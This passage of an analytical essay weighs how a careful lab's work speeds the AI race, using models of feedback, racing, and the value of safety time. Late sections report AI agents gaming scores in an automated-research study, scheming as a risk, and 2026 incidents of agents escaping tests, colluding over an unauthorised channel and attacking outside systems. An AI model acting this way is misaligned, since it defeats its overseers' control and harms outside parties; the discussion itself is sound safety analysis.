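Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does include separate labs. He starts with a single loop and defines

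$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{g}{\sigma}$$

where $g$ is how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity, after losses in testing and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, a small gain in capability grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the gain shrinks. Spending more money speeds up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}$. The length of the cycle also sets a limit. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and each cycle takes six months, a gain can't double faster than every six months, however much the lab spends. On a two-year timeline that allows four doublings at most.

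When there are several labs, each one's gains also make the others more productive. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two labs produces a gain of 0.8 at that lab in the next cycle and 0.3 at the other. $\mathcal{R}$ is then 1.1, so gains grow from cycle to cycle. If one lab closed, or if both kept their work secret, $\mathcal{R}$ would fall to 0.8 and gains would shrink. A lab might therefore contribute most to the race through what its rivals learn from it or the tools it sells them.

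Burtsev compares three closed labs with an open group that puts in a fifth less effort but shares much more. The open group reaches AGI in 9.75 years instead of 10.4, about eight months sooner. It then reaches superintelligence in another 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed labs. If sharing works like this, it shortens the time between AGI and superintelligence more than the time before AGI, so counting only the days before AGI misses most of its effect.

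However, these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. He made up the values for the strength of the feedback and the amount of sharing. He set the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, to match the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. To apply his model to the careful lab, someone would have to measure how much of the lab's progress reaches each rival and how long that takes.

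## How quickly rivals catch up and whether they respond

Nobody has measured how much of one lab's progress reaches its rivals, but the public can see how soon they match it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes this easy to track because it compares models released years apart. Suppose Anthropic sets a record on the index and OpenAI beats it 60 days later. Without Anthropic's model, the public would have waited 60 days longer for a model that capable, provided OpenAI had still released the same model on the same day.

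### Anthropic's records

Four of Anthropic's models have a claim to a completed record. OpenAI ended all four.

| Model | Released | Passed by | Days until passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | o1-mini | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 86 |

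The last two rows depend on the edition of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. In the mid-2026 edition, Opus 4.6 scored higher than every earlier model but slightly lower than GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out the same day. In the September edition, Opus 4.6 scored just below a model from the previous December, so it never led.

Fable 5 is less stable still. The mid-2026 edition puts it 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April. In late July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of it, which would have ended any record after 30 days. Only the September edition has Fable 5 ahead of both, and on those scores its record lasted until OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. So the average for the four models is 53 days or 31, depending on whether Fable 5 counts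 as a record. (Fable 5.2, which came out in November, is too recent to include.)

Models usually hold the lead only briefly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model led for about seven weeks. But OpenAI often beat its own record. On the September scores, OpenAI held the record for 668 of the 917 days between the launches of Claude 3 Opus and Astra, Anthropic for 210 and Google for 39.

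The number of days also exaggerates how much a record matters, because it doesn't reflect how close the next-best model was. Without Fable 5, the public would have waited 86 days for a model as good, but in the meantime would have had GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than one point lower. Removing every Anthropic model from the September table, with nothing else changed, never lowers the best available score by more than 1.2 points. The average reduction over the 917 days is about 0.2 points, or five days of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

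### Why this is only a rough guide

That calculation assumes that rivals would have done exactly the same things without Anthropic. It also treats the day a lab releases a model as the day it learned how to build one.

OpenAI's o1 held the second-longest lead on the index, a little over three months from December 2024. But OpenAI had a better model than o1 for nearly all of that time. According to Epoch's mid-2026 table, it announced o3 on 20 December, three days after o1's release, although customers couldn't use o3 until April. Anthropic has also had a better model than those it had released for general use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that some of Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws when Anthropic announced it in April. Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use, followed two months later.

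A better estimate of how far a lab moved the research frontier would be

$$G = D + a - r + k$$

Here $D$ is the number of days between the two releases. The leader had its model for $a$ days before releasing it, and the rival had an equally good one for $r$ days before its own release. Without the leader to copy or chase, the rival would have needed $k$ more days. If $D$ is 86, $a$ is 60, $r$ is 90 and $k$ is 20, the leader moved the frontier by $G = 86 + 60 - 90 + 20 = 76$ days. If $r$ is 170 instead, $G$ is −4, so the rival would have got there first anyway. Outsiders know only $D$, which could be higher or lower than $G$. Even with a correct $G$, working out the change in the date of AGI also requires the pass-through.

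In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi writes that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 after three days because someone had found a way around its safeguards. He expected it back within about two weeks. While it was withdrawn, rivals could not study its answers or lose customers to it.

The choice of index matters too. Astra didn't pass Anthropic on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra's launch. Willison (2026) noted on launch day that Astra scored five points less than Fable 5.1 on the version of the index then in use. A few days later, Artificial Analysis changed its tests and the two models tied.

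### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch's estimate the previous October was three months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year, so four months may slightly understate the lag. But the more recent Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, fits the four-month estimate well, since it reached a score that closed models had first passed in early March.

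Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months. If AGI is two years away, a lab at the frontier should therefore expect many others to reach its present level well before then.

However, these lags measure how fast rivals catch up after a leader has shown which approach works, while the pass-through depends on how soon they would have found the researcher's training method by themselves. A follower that is four months behind might have needed a year without the leader's example.

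### A race that rewards cutting corners

A rival can respond to a competitor by doing more research or taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the second response. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

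Success is worth 1 to the winning team and $1-e$ to the others, where $e$ is their enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't mind who wins if $e=0$, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if $e=1$.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at

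$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. The next table applies their formulas with $\mu$ set at 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

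The percentages are the chances of disaster. Adding teams raises the chance here, but it can lower it if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions, more teams make it likelier that the winner is capable enough to take precautions and still win. Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team has more reason to skip precautions if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

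When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, $e$. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. If a second lab narrows the gap to 0.3, the risk rises to 70 percent. So a lab that is catching up makes the leader more reckless, even if the lab catching up has good intentions, while a leader that pulls further ahead can be more careful. This weakens the argument that a careful lab does no harm by keeping up, since the leads on Epoch's index are so small.

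The model has two large gaps, though. All its teams have the same motives, so it includes no lab that would accept losing to stay safe. It also leaves out calendar time, so it cannot show whether a race is more dangerous when AGI is two years away than when it is twenty.

### Races won early and races won late

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does include the length of the race. Winning takes $W$ rounds of development. The winner gets a large prize $B$, and the labs also share ordinary revenue $b$ in every round. Careful labs pay an extra cost each round and move at speed 1. Careless labs move at a higher speed $s$ but have a probability $p_r$ of a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. In each round, a careless lab may also be found out and lose that round's revenue.

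The simulation follows 100 labs that meet in pairs and tend to imitate whichever labs are earning more. A lab can always be careful, always be careless, or start out careful and then copy what its rival did in the previous round.

In an early race, the prize per round, $B/W$, is much larger than $b$, so speed decides nearly everything. Two careless labs earn $s$ times as much per round as two careful ones but keep it with probability only $1-p_r$. Being careful is therefore better for both if

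$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

That doesn't mean they will be careful. Suppose a lab thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful lab shares the prize with a careful rival and gets nothing against a careless one. A careless lab takes the whole prize from a careful rival and shares it with a careless one. Care then spreads only if

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

If careless labs are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them a dilemma zone, where every lab would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness takes over. With more than two labs in each race, the zone grows until care doesn't spread by itself at any level of risk.

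In a late race, the prize is so distant that ordinary revenue matters more, and careful labs do best unless setbacks and detection are both unlikely. The dilemma can then reverse, with labs being more careful than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the approach to networks in which some competitors have far more influence than others. The best behaviour for the group also depends on the time-scale in these networks.

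The advice to take risks shouldn't be applied to AI takeover, because the model defines welfare as the labs' average payoff. Even in the version with shared disasters, only the competing labs share the harm, but a misaligned AGI would harm everyone else as well.

The thresholds for an early race don't contain $W$, so once a race is short, making it a little shorter doesn't change how the labs behave. On a long timeline, acceleration could turn a late race, where labs benefit from being careful, into an early one, where they usually don't. This supports the recruiter's view that a little extra speed matters less when AGI is close, but only because labs are already under pressure to cut corners.

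The model gives less support to another of the recruiter's arguments. Adding labs that copy their rivals' behaviour helps limit carelessness in a late race when detection is unlikely, but it doesn't change the outcome of an early race. A lab that promises to be careful as long as its rivals are may therefore have little influence on them if one quick win decides the race.

A two-year timeline may not mean an early race in this sense, because that depends on the size of the prize relative to ordinary revenue. Labs that already earn a lot from their products have more to lose by being caught. Han and colleagues also treat AGI as the prize of a single race, though they expect it to require solving several problems that might take different lengths of time.

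### What rivals have actually done

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and Altman said publicly that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1. When Google took the record with Gemini 3 Pro that November, Altman told his staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI retook the record 23 days later.

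These cases show that rivals respond. Nobody trains a frontier model from scratch in 11 days, and probably not in 23, so OpenAI must have already done most of the research. The response may have moved the release dates by weeks and sped up the research by much less. None of the three was a response to Anthropic.

The evidence about Anthropic consists mostly of launches that happened close together. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and Astra two days after Fable 5.1. The companies may well have timed these launches against each other, but moving a launch by a few days doesn't show that anyone's research sped up. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* calls Fable 5.2 a "response" to Google's Gemini 4 models but gives no evidence that Anthropic changed its plans. Google then released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.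 Artificial Analysis (2026) described this as Google further speeding up its release schedule, but Neon was only slightly more capable than the previous model, and a company can release models more often by improving each one less.

Meta is a better example of a rival that changed what it was doing. Its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, when the better of the two scored lower than a model OpenAI had released the previous September. Meta replaced much of its research organisation with a new lab, whose first model, Muse Spark, came out a year after Llama 4. By then Meta was about five months behind the frontier, down from seven. It was responding to its own failure and to the whole field, so nobody can attribute the improvement to one competitor. But the response took about a year, so a two-year timeline leaves room for one like it, but not for many.

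Epoch finds that its index rose by a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. If each new record made rivals do faster research, the index might have risen more and more steeply. The steady rise is only weak evidence against a response, because progress might have slowed without the competition. The trend may also have changed since. Globaia, whose dashboard uses Epoch's scores, puts Fable 5.2 at 174, well above the old trend, though it warns that earlier scores can shift when Epoch refits the index. It leaves open whether the jump is a one-off. Even if faster progress continues, AI's growing help with AI research could explain it as well as competition does.

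### Responding without spare chips

A lab that already uses every chip it can get has fewer ways to respond. It can order more, but on a two-year timeline many of them would arrive too late. In the meantime, labs that spend more are mostly competing for existing chips. Their spending raises chip prices and may change how the labs rank, but it speeds up the field as a whole very little.

But a lab without spare chips can still change how it uses the ones it has. Suppose it uses half of them for research, then moves another 5 percent of the total from serving customers to research. Research then has 10 percent more computing power. With the exponent from the middle of Kwa's range, software progress speeds up by about 7 percent, so the lab gains 12 days over six months. But it loses revenue, and it can't keep doing this for long if investors want to see sales.

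A rival could respond by taking chips from safety research, or by releasing a model after two weeks of testing instead of the planned six. These responses need no new hardware and lose few customers, so they may be the most tempting on a short timeline. They also reduce preparation for AGI even if it arrives no sooner, and a calculation that counts only how many days sooner AGI arrives would miss that loss.

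A shortage of chips keeps rivals from speeding up in response to the careful lab, but it also makes the lab easier to replace if it closes. Rivals could buy or rent the chips it no longer used, and would replace most of the work for which chips are the bottleneck. In the example of five equal labs, they replaced four fifths of the lost work, so the closure delayed AGI by 30 days. If they replaced 95 percent, the delay would be only about a week.

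## What a month of preparation is worth as AGI approaches

Hardly anyone has published estimates of how much each extra month of preparation reduces takeover risk. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) comes closest. It describes five plans, each needing less political will than the one before and leaving less time for safety work. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and his AI forecasts for 2025 ranked second out of 413 entries, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026).

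| Plan | Who has to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | Ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Little |
| E | Almost nobody | Little or none |

His estimates of takeover risk range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. To get from there to the value of a month, suppose that every doubling of the time for safety work removes the same amount of risk. If $T$ is that time in months and $T_E$ is the time under Plan E, the curve through the two ends is

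$$R(T)=7+68\,\frac{\ln(120/T)}{\ln(120/T_E)}$$

where $R$ is the takeover risk in percent. $T_E$ is a guess. If it is one month, each doubling removes 9.8 points of risk, and if it is one week, each doubling removes 7.5. The next table shows how many points the curve adds when a month disappears. The last column sets $T_E$ at one month but assumes that time explains only a quarter of the gap between the plans.

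| Time for safety work falls | $T_E$ is a month | $T_E$ is a week | Time explains a quarter of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 months to 2 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| From 6 months to 5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| From 24 months to 23 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| From 120 months to 119 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Two data points aren't enough to determine the curve's shape. The shape hardly matters at 24 months, where a straight line between the same data points gives a similar result, adding 0.57 points for every month lost, but at three months the curve in the first column gives ten times as much as the straight line.

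### What the curve mixes together

The last column is there because the plans differ in much more than time. Governments that were alarmed enough to agree on Plan A would also pay for safety research, inspect data centres and stop companies from cutting corners. Ten more years would not do the same for a company that ignores the problem. Much of the drop in risk might come from the single step between a company that doesn't care and one that does, and then extra months would have little left to do. A quarter is only an example of how much this could shrink the numbers. (At 24 months it comes to about 0.005 points a day, which happens to be the figure invented for the researcher's first calculation.)

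She also can't use the 24-month row for her two-year timeline, because Greenblatt counts only the months that somebody spends on safety. Under Plan C, those months come out of the leading company's lead. Suppose the careful lab is six months ahead and would spend all six on safety. If her training method moves every lab forward by a month, AGI comes a month sooner, but the lead is still six months and the risk on the curve doesn't rise, though the world loses a month of ordinary preparation that the curve doesn't count. If rivals learn enough from the coding assistant to catch up by a month, the lead falls to five months and risk rises by 0.6 to 2.6 points, even if AGI comes no sooner. If the lab keeps her method secret and gains a month on everyone, risk falls by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

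So the steep part of the curve applies to changes in the lead, and only if the leader really would spend it on safety.

After the first decade or two of delay, an extra month could add risk. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan doesn't aim for fifty years. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Each country might also hide about 1.5 percent of the existing chips, which could be enough for a secret project to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university-sized cluster might eventually be enough, and inspectors couldn't find every cluster of that size.

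### Why the AI 2040 roadmap pauses late

*AI 2040* also considers what should happen if there is no such deal. Its alignment roadmap, which the writers call a very rough draft, focuses on a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals and must decide when to use its lead. Greenblatt worked on this too, so it isn't independent support for his estimates.

The roadmap's default is for the company to keep advancing its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, if people could trust them. The company should then stop making them more capable and spend most of its lead making them trustworthy before handing the work over. It should keep a little of the lead in reserve, because the AI systems will also need time to build their successors carefully.

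The main argument for waiting this long is that safety work goes faster with help from more capable AI systems. Past the pause point, though, human understanding would likely become the bottleneck, according to the roadmap. An even more capable system wouldn't get more done, because people would have to hold it back until they had checked its work.

This assumes the risk before the pause is fairly low, which depends on control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that keep an AI system from doing serious damage even if it tries. If control would fail before the pause point, the company may have to stop sooner. It can also stop sooner if its lead is unusually large, or if its security is so bad that Chinese developers advance mostly by stealing its models and methods. In that last case, slowing down barely shrinks the company's lead, because the followers slow down too.

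Other circumstances favour going further. Control might still work on more capable systems, and safety research might be limited by the AI systems' abilities rather than by the people checking it. The company might have a method that it is confident will prevent scheming, in which an AI system secretly works towards its own goals. Or it might need more capable AI for another solution, such as enhancing human intelligence. A safety team that cannot stop its employer might also have to wait for better systems and do what it can with them.

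A rough estimate in the roadmap gives an idea of how much faster late safety work might be. If AI multiplies the labour going into capabilities research by $c$, it multiplies the labour going into safety research by

$$s=c^{0.6}$$

because safety research is more confused and its results are harder to check. When $c$ is 3, $s$ is about 1.9. When $c$ is 15, $s$ is about 5, so a month's pause at that point gives safety researchers as much as five months of unaided work.

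But the same formula makes late months look bad if nobody pauses. If progress in both fields is proportional to labour, then at a $c$ of 15, capabilities advance fifteen times as fast and safety five times as fast. Each step in capability therefore gets only a third as much safety work as it would if AI helped neither field. On these assumptions, the months just before AGI are the most valuable if a lab stops, but also the most dangerous if it continues. Even for a lab that stops, the roadmap describes AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan.

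### An experiment with automated safety researchers

The exponent of 0.6 is a guess, but there is now some direct evidence that AI systems can do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

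Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly chose a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open-weight model on one chip, and got a score. It could also see what the other four had found. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A method didn't count if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

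The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents hadn't been told about, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop ideas for seven of the failures, and proposed 30. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But on three of them, no human idea both helped and passed the check on other abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

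Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck in the scoring inflates it. The people were experienced, but researchers at frontier labs might have done better. Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour to run (without the chip it trains on), and the people were paid $150. Even if every agent were much worse than every person, a lab could afford to run many of them.

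A second test is closer to what the roadmap describes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The version Anthropic released, with full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

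These agents already exist, so they make a month more valuable now as well as later. All this therefore isn't proof that late months will be worth far more than the ones the recruiter is using up. And if the agents can reduce a known failure in a day or two, losing a month of that work does little harm. The work they can't do yet still takes months. They could start only after somebody had found a failure and built a test for it, and a new failure in a more capable model won't come with a test.

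Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as the failures get harder. Some may show up only after a model has worked on its own for days, so a single experiment could take weeks instead of half an hour. Feedback is easier to get in capabilities research, so alignment research could fall behind even as it speeds up.

### Research that nobody can check

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. A monitor caught the cheating because it could check the attempts against rules and scores. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about the parts of alignment research that have no such rules or scores. For their argument, they assume that the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

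Before using its next model, a lab needs to know how likely the model is to be scheming. Researchers can't measure this directly, because nobody can safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. They have to rely on indirect tests, and judge how informative those tests are and how far they share the same blind spots. Suppose a lab runs five tests, each of which would miss a scheming model 20 percent of the time. The chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000 if the tests fail independently, but 1 in 5 if they share one blind spot.

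Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make such mistakes harder to find. Copies of the same model share training, so they tend to make the same errors. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that lets the model being tested recognize the test. The first clear sign of a wrong safety assessment could be a catastrophe, whereas a wrong theory in physics eventually fails an experiment and somebody corrects it.

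If they are right, a month of automated research could have negative value. It might produce enough convincing evidence to persuade a lab to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited. Nate Soares expects something like this even under *AI 2040*'s preferred plan. In Zvi's collection of reactions, Soares predicts that people working with AI systems on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers, though he hopes the attempt might reveal enough warning signs to make governments shut everything down.

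Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often the research would go wrong in the ways they describe, but their point about checking implies a limit on how fast it could go. If people now spend a fifth of their time on a safety project judging whether the results are right, and AI makes the rest instantaneous, the project goes at most five times as fast. The much greater speed-up that Bostrom assumes for the first months after AGI would then need more people to judge the results, or AI systems that people already had good reason to trust.

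### From which period a push takes time

The remaining time falls roughly into three periods. In the first, which presumably includes the present, people do most of the research with some help from AI. In the second, just before AI research is automated, AI multiplies the labour of capabilities researchers by 3 to 15. The third is takeoff, when AI does nearly all the research. The roadmap's pause would come at the start of takeoff.

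The first period may be nearly over. Anthropic's staff estimate that their productivity has grown fourfold. If they were right, Anthropic would already be in the second period, but their estimate is probably too high.

A month of safety research is probably worth more in each period than in the one before. If an unaided month counts as 1, a month in the second period counts as about 3 on average by the roadmap's estimate, and a month of the pause might count as 5 if people can check the results.

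For laws and institutions, by contrast, a month before takeoff is worth more than a month during it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that takeoff will force decisions much faster than human institutions can make them, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. A law that needs a year of hearings needs them before takeoff, and a month during takeoff is of little use to a legislature unless someone has already drafted the bill.

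The kind of push determines which of these months disappears:

- **A one-off discovery that everyone copies** takes its month from the first period. The labs skip a month of work with today's systems, and then pass through the later periods at the usual pace, only sooner. If shortages slow them down afterwards, some of the time comes back in a later period, as Christiano hoped.
- **A sustained speed-up** takes the same fraction from every period for as long as it lasts.
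- **Money for chips** that arrive in a year's time takes little from the present and more from the second and third periods.
- **Help for the lab in second place** takes time out of the leader's pause, if there is going to be one.

Suppose the researcher's two years consist of 18 months in the first period, five in the second and one in the third, and that she speeds up the whole field by 0.1 percent throughout. She shortens the first period by about 0.55 days, the second by 0.15 and the third by 0.03. With the periods weighted by 1, 3 and 5, every safety researcher loses the equivalent of about 1.2 days of unaided work, compared with 0.7 days if all months were equal. Giving later months more weight increases the loss from a sustained speed-up by only about 60 percent, because just six of the 24 months fall in the second and third periods.

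If the coding assistant helps the second lab catch up by one day, and the leader would have spent that day on its pause, every safety researcher loses the equivalent of five days of unaided work. That is four times the harm she does by speeding up the field for two years. If the lab's own lead grows by a day and it uses the day in the same way, the gain is equally large. On these numbers, she should worry more about who learns from her work than about how much it speeds up the field.

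The recruiter might reply that her training method is a one-off discovery, so it only uses up a month from the first period, when months are worth less. This is reasonable for safety research, especially the kind that agents can now do in a day, but much less so for politics, because the first period may be nearly all the time available for it.

Some political dates are also fixed, regardless of when AGI arrives. *AI 2040* assumes that AI will dominate the American presidential election of 2028 and that the new president will choose a plan in 2029. The election is in November and the inauguration is in January. If takeoff would otherwise begin in March 2029, bringing it forward by a month would take away about half of the new government's time to act beforehand. If takeoff would otherwise begin in the summer of 2028, the new president would take office too late to act beforehand, with or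 without the extra month.

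## Who would lead instead, and whether a careful lab would use its lead for safety

An extra day of lead reduces takeover risk only if the careful lab spends it on safety and the counterfactual leader would not have. It also matters whether the rival would race at all if the careful lab held back. In Carlsmith's stag hunt between two countries that could build superintelligence, one of them faces these chances of extinction, assuming that it gets there first if it rushes:

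| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 50% | 50% |
| You hold back | 60% | 10% |

Rushing lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival rushes regardless, and raises it by 40 if the rival would hold back. If $q$ is the probability that the rival rushes regardless, holding back carries a risk of $10 + 50q$ percent, compared with 50 percent for rushing, so rushing is safer only if $q$ is above 80 percent. If the country would win only half the races in which both rush, $q$ has to be above 89 percent.

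Those thresholds fall if the country also cares who is in charge afterwards. Suppose it values a future it controls at 1, a future its rival controls at $v$, and the outcome if neither rushes at the average of the two. If $v$ is 0.5, rushing is better once $q$ is above 37 percent. If $v$ is below about 0.11, the country should rush even against a rival that is certain to hold back, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. So the case for racing can come almost entirely from disliking a future the rival controls. Two American labs presumably dislike each other's futures less than two hostile governments do, so their threshold should be nearer 80 percent.

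The researcher's formula includes the 10-point benefit of having the careful lab lead, as $D$, but omits the 40-point harm of spoiling a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. If her work raises her lab's chance of leading by one in a thousand but lowers the chance of a joint slowdown by one in four thousand, the harm cancels the benefit.

### How different the labs are

Carlsmith invented the 50 and the 60, and nobody has measured how much takeover risk differs between real labs. The labs' written promises show little difference. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders sent three labs a letter quoting their pledges, which Zvi reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that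 the company couldn't reduce, and OpenAI promised to halt at its critical threshold until it had strong safeguards.

By the time Sanders quoted these pledges, Anthropic had withdrawn its own. OpenAI had just invoked its critical threshold for Astra. According to Zvi, it locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman still meant to release it soon, and did so in September. Written pledges are a poor basis for ranking labs, since they would have put Anthropic last of the three that summer.

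The labs' own reports on their models are a little more informative. Zvi values the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, because they often contain facts that embarrass the company. He worries that xAI or Meta could easily game such a report. The two front-runners, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also becoming more alike. Altman now says OpenAI's older safety framework focused too much on finished models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before training too.

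The accidents of 2026 show larger differences, though they are hard to interpret. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR found about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Zvi adds that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, which OpenAI noticed only after the attack. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes later incidents at OpenAI, including an agent that reached a public chatbot service during training and unauthorised access to government websites.

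Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own work and reported that their models had also escaped control. Amodei calls the incidents elsewhere, including those at Anthropic, similar but less severe. He is not a neutral judge, but nothing in the public record suggests that Anthropic had an attack on the scale of July's. Still, the number of incidents a lab reports depends on how many agents it runs, how hard it looks for incidents and how much it publishes. A lab that never reviewed its old tests would have a cleaner record than one that did. Any extra care Anthropic took also failed to keep its models inside their tests.

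For the researcher, the important difference is in what each lab would do with a lead. Let $c$ be the probability that the careful lab would spend it on safety, $r$ the same probability for the counterfactual leader, and $B$ the risk that spending it would remove. Then

$$D=(c-r)\,B$$

On the steepest curve drawn from Greenblatt's estimates, having three months for safety work instead of one lowers risk by about 15 points. If $c$ is 60 percent, $D$ is 3 points when $r$ is 40 percent and nearly 8 when $r$ is 10 percent. Both values are below the 10 points in her first calculation, although everyday differences in care could add to them.

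### Two ways to slow down alone

Carlsmith distinguishes burning a lead from dropping out of the race, which means slowing down even though rivals will overtake. A lab that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results, but its rivals go on posing the risk that it wanted to avoid. A lab that burns a lead stays level with them or better, but has only as much time as the lead has bought. If it is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $s$ of its rivals' speed, the lead lasts

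$$\frac{L}{1-s}$$

months. A three-month lead therefore pays for a complete stop of three months, or for six months at half speed. Carlsmith warns that if everyone races in order to have a lead to burn, nobody may have much of one.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a promise to stop if necessary with something closer to a promise to give up a lead if it has one. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the protective measures each would require, and committed the company to pausing development if the measures weren't ready. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

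An Anthropic executive said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company's statement also mentioned the lack of effective regulation (quoted in Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

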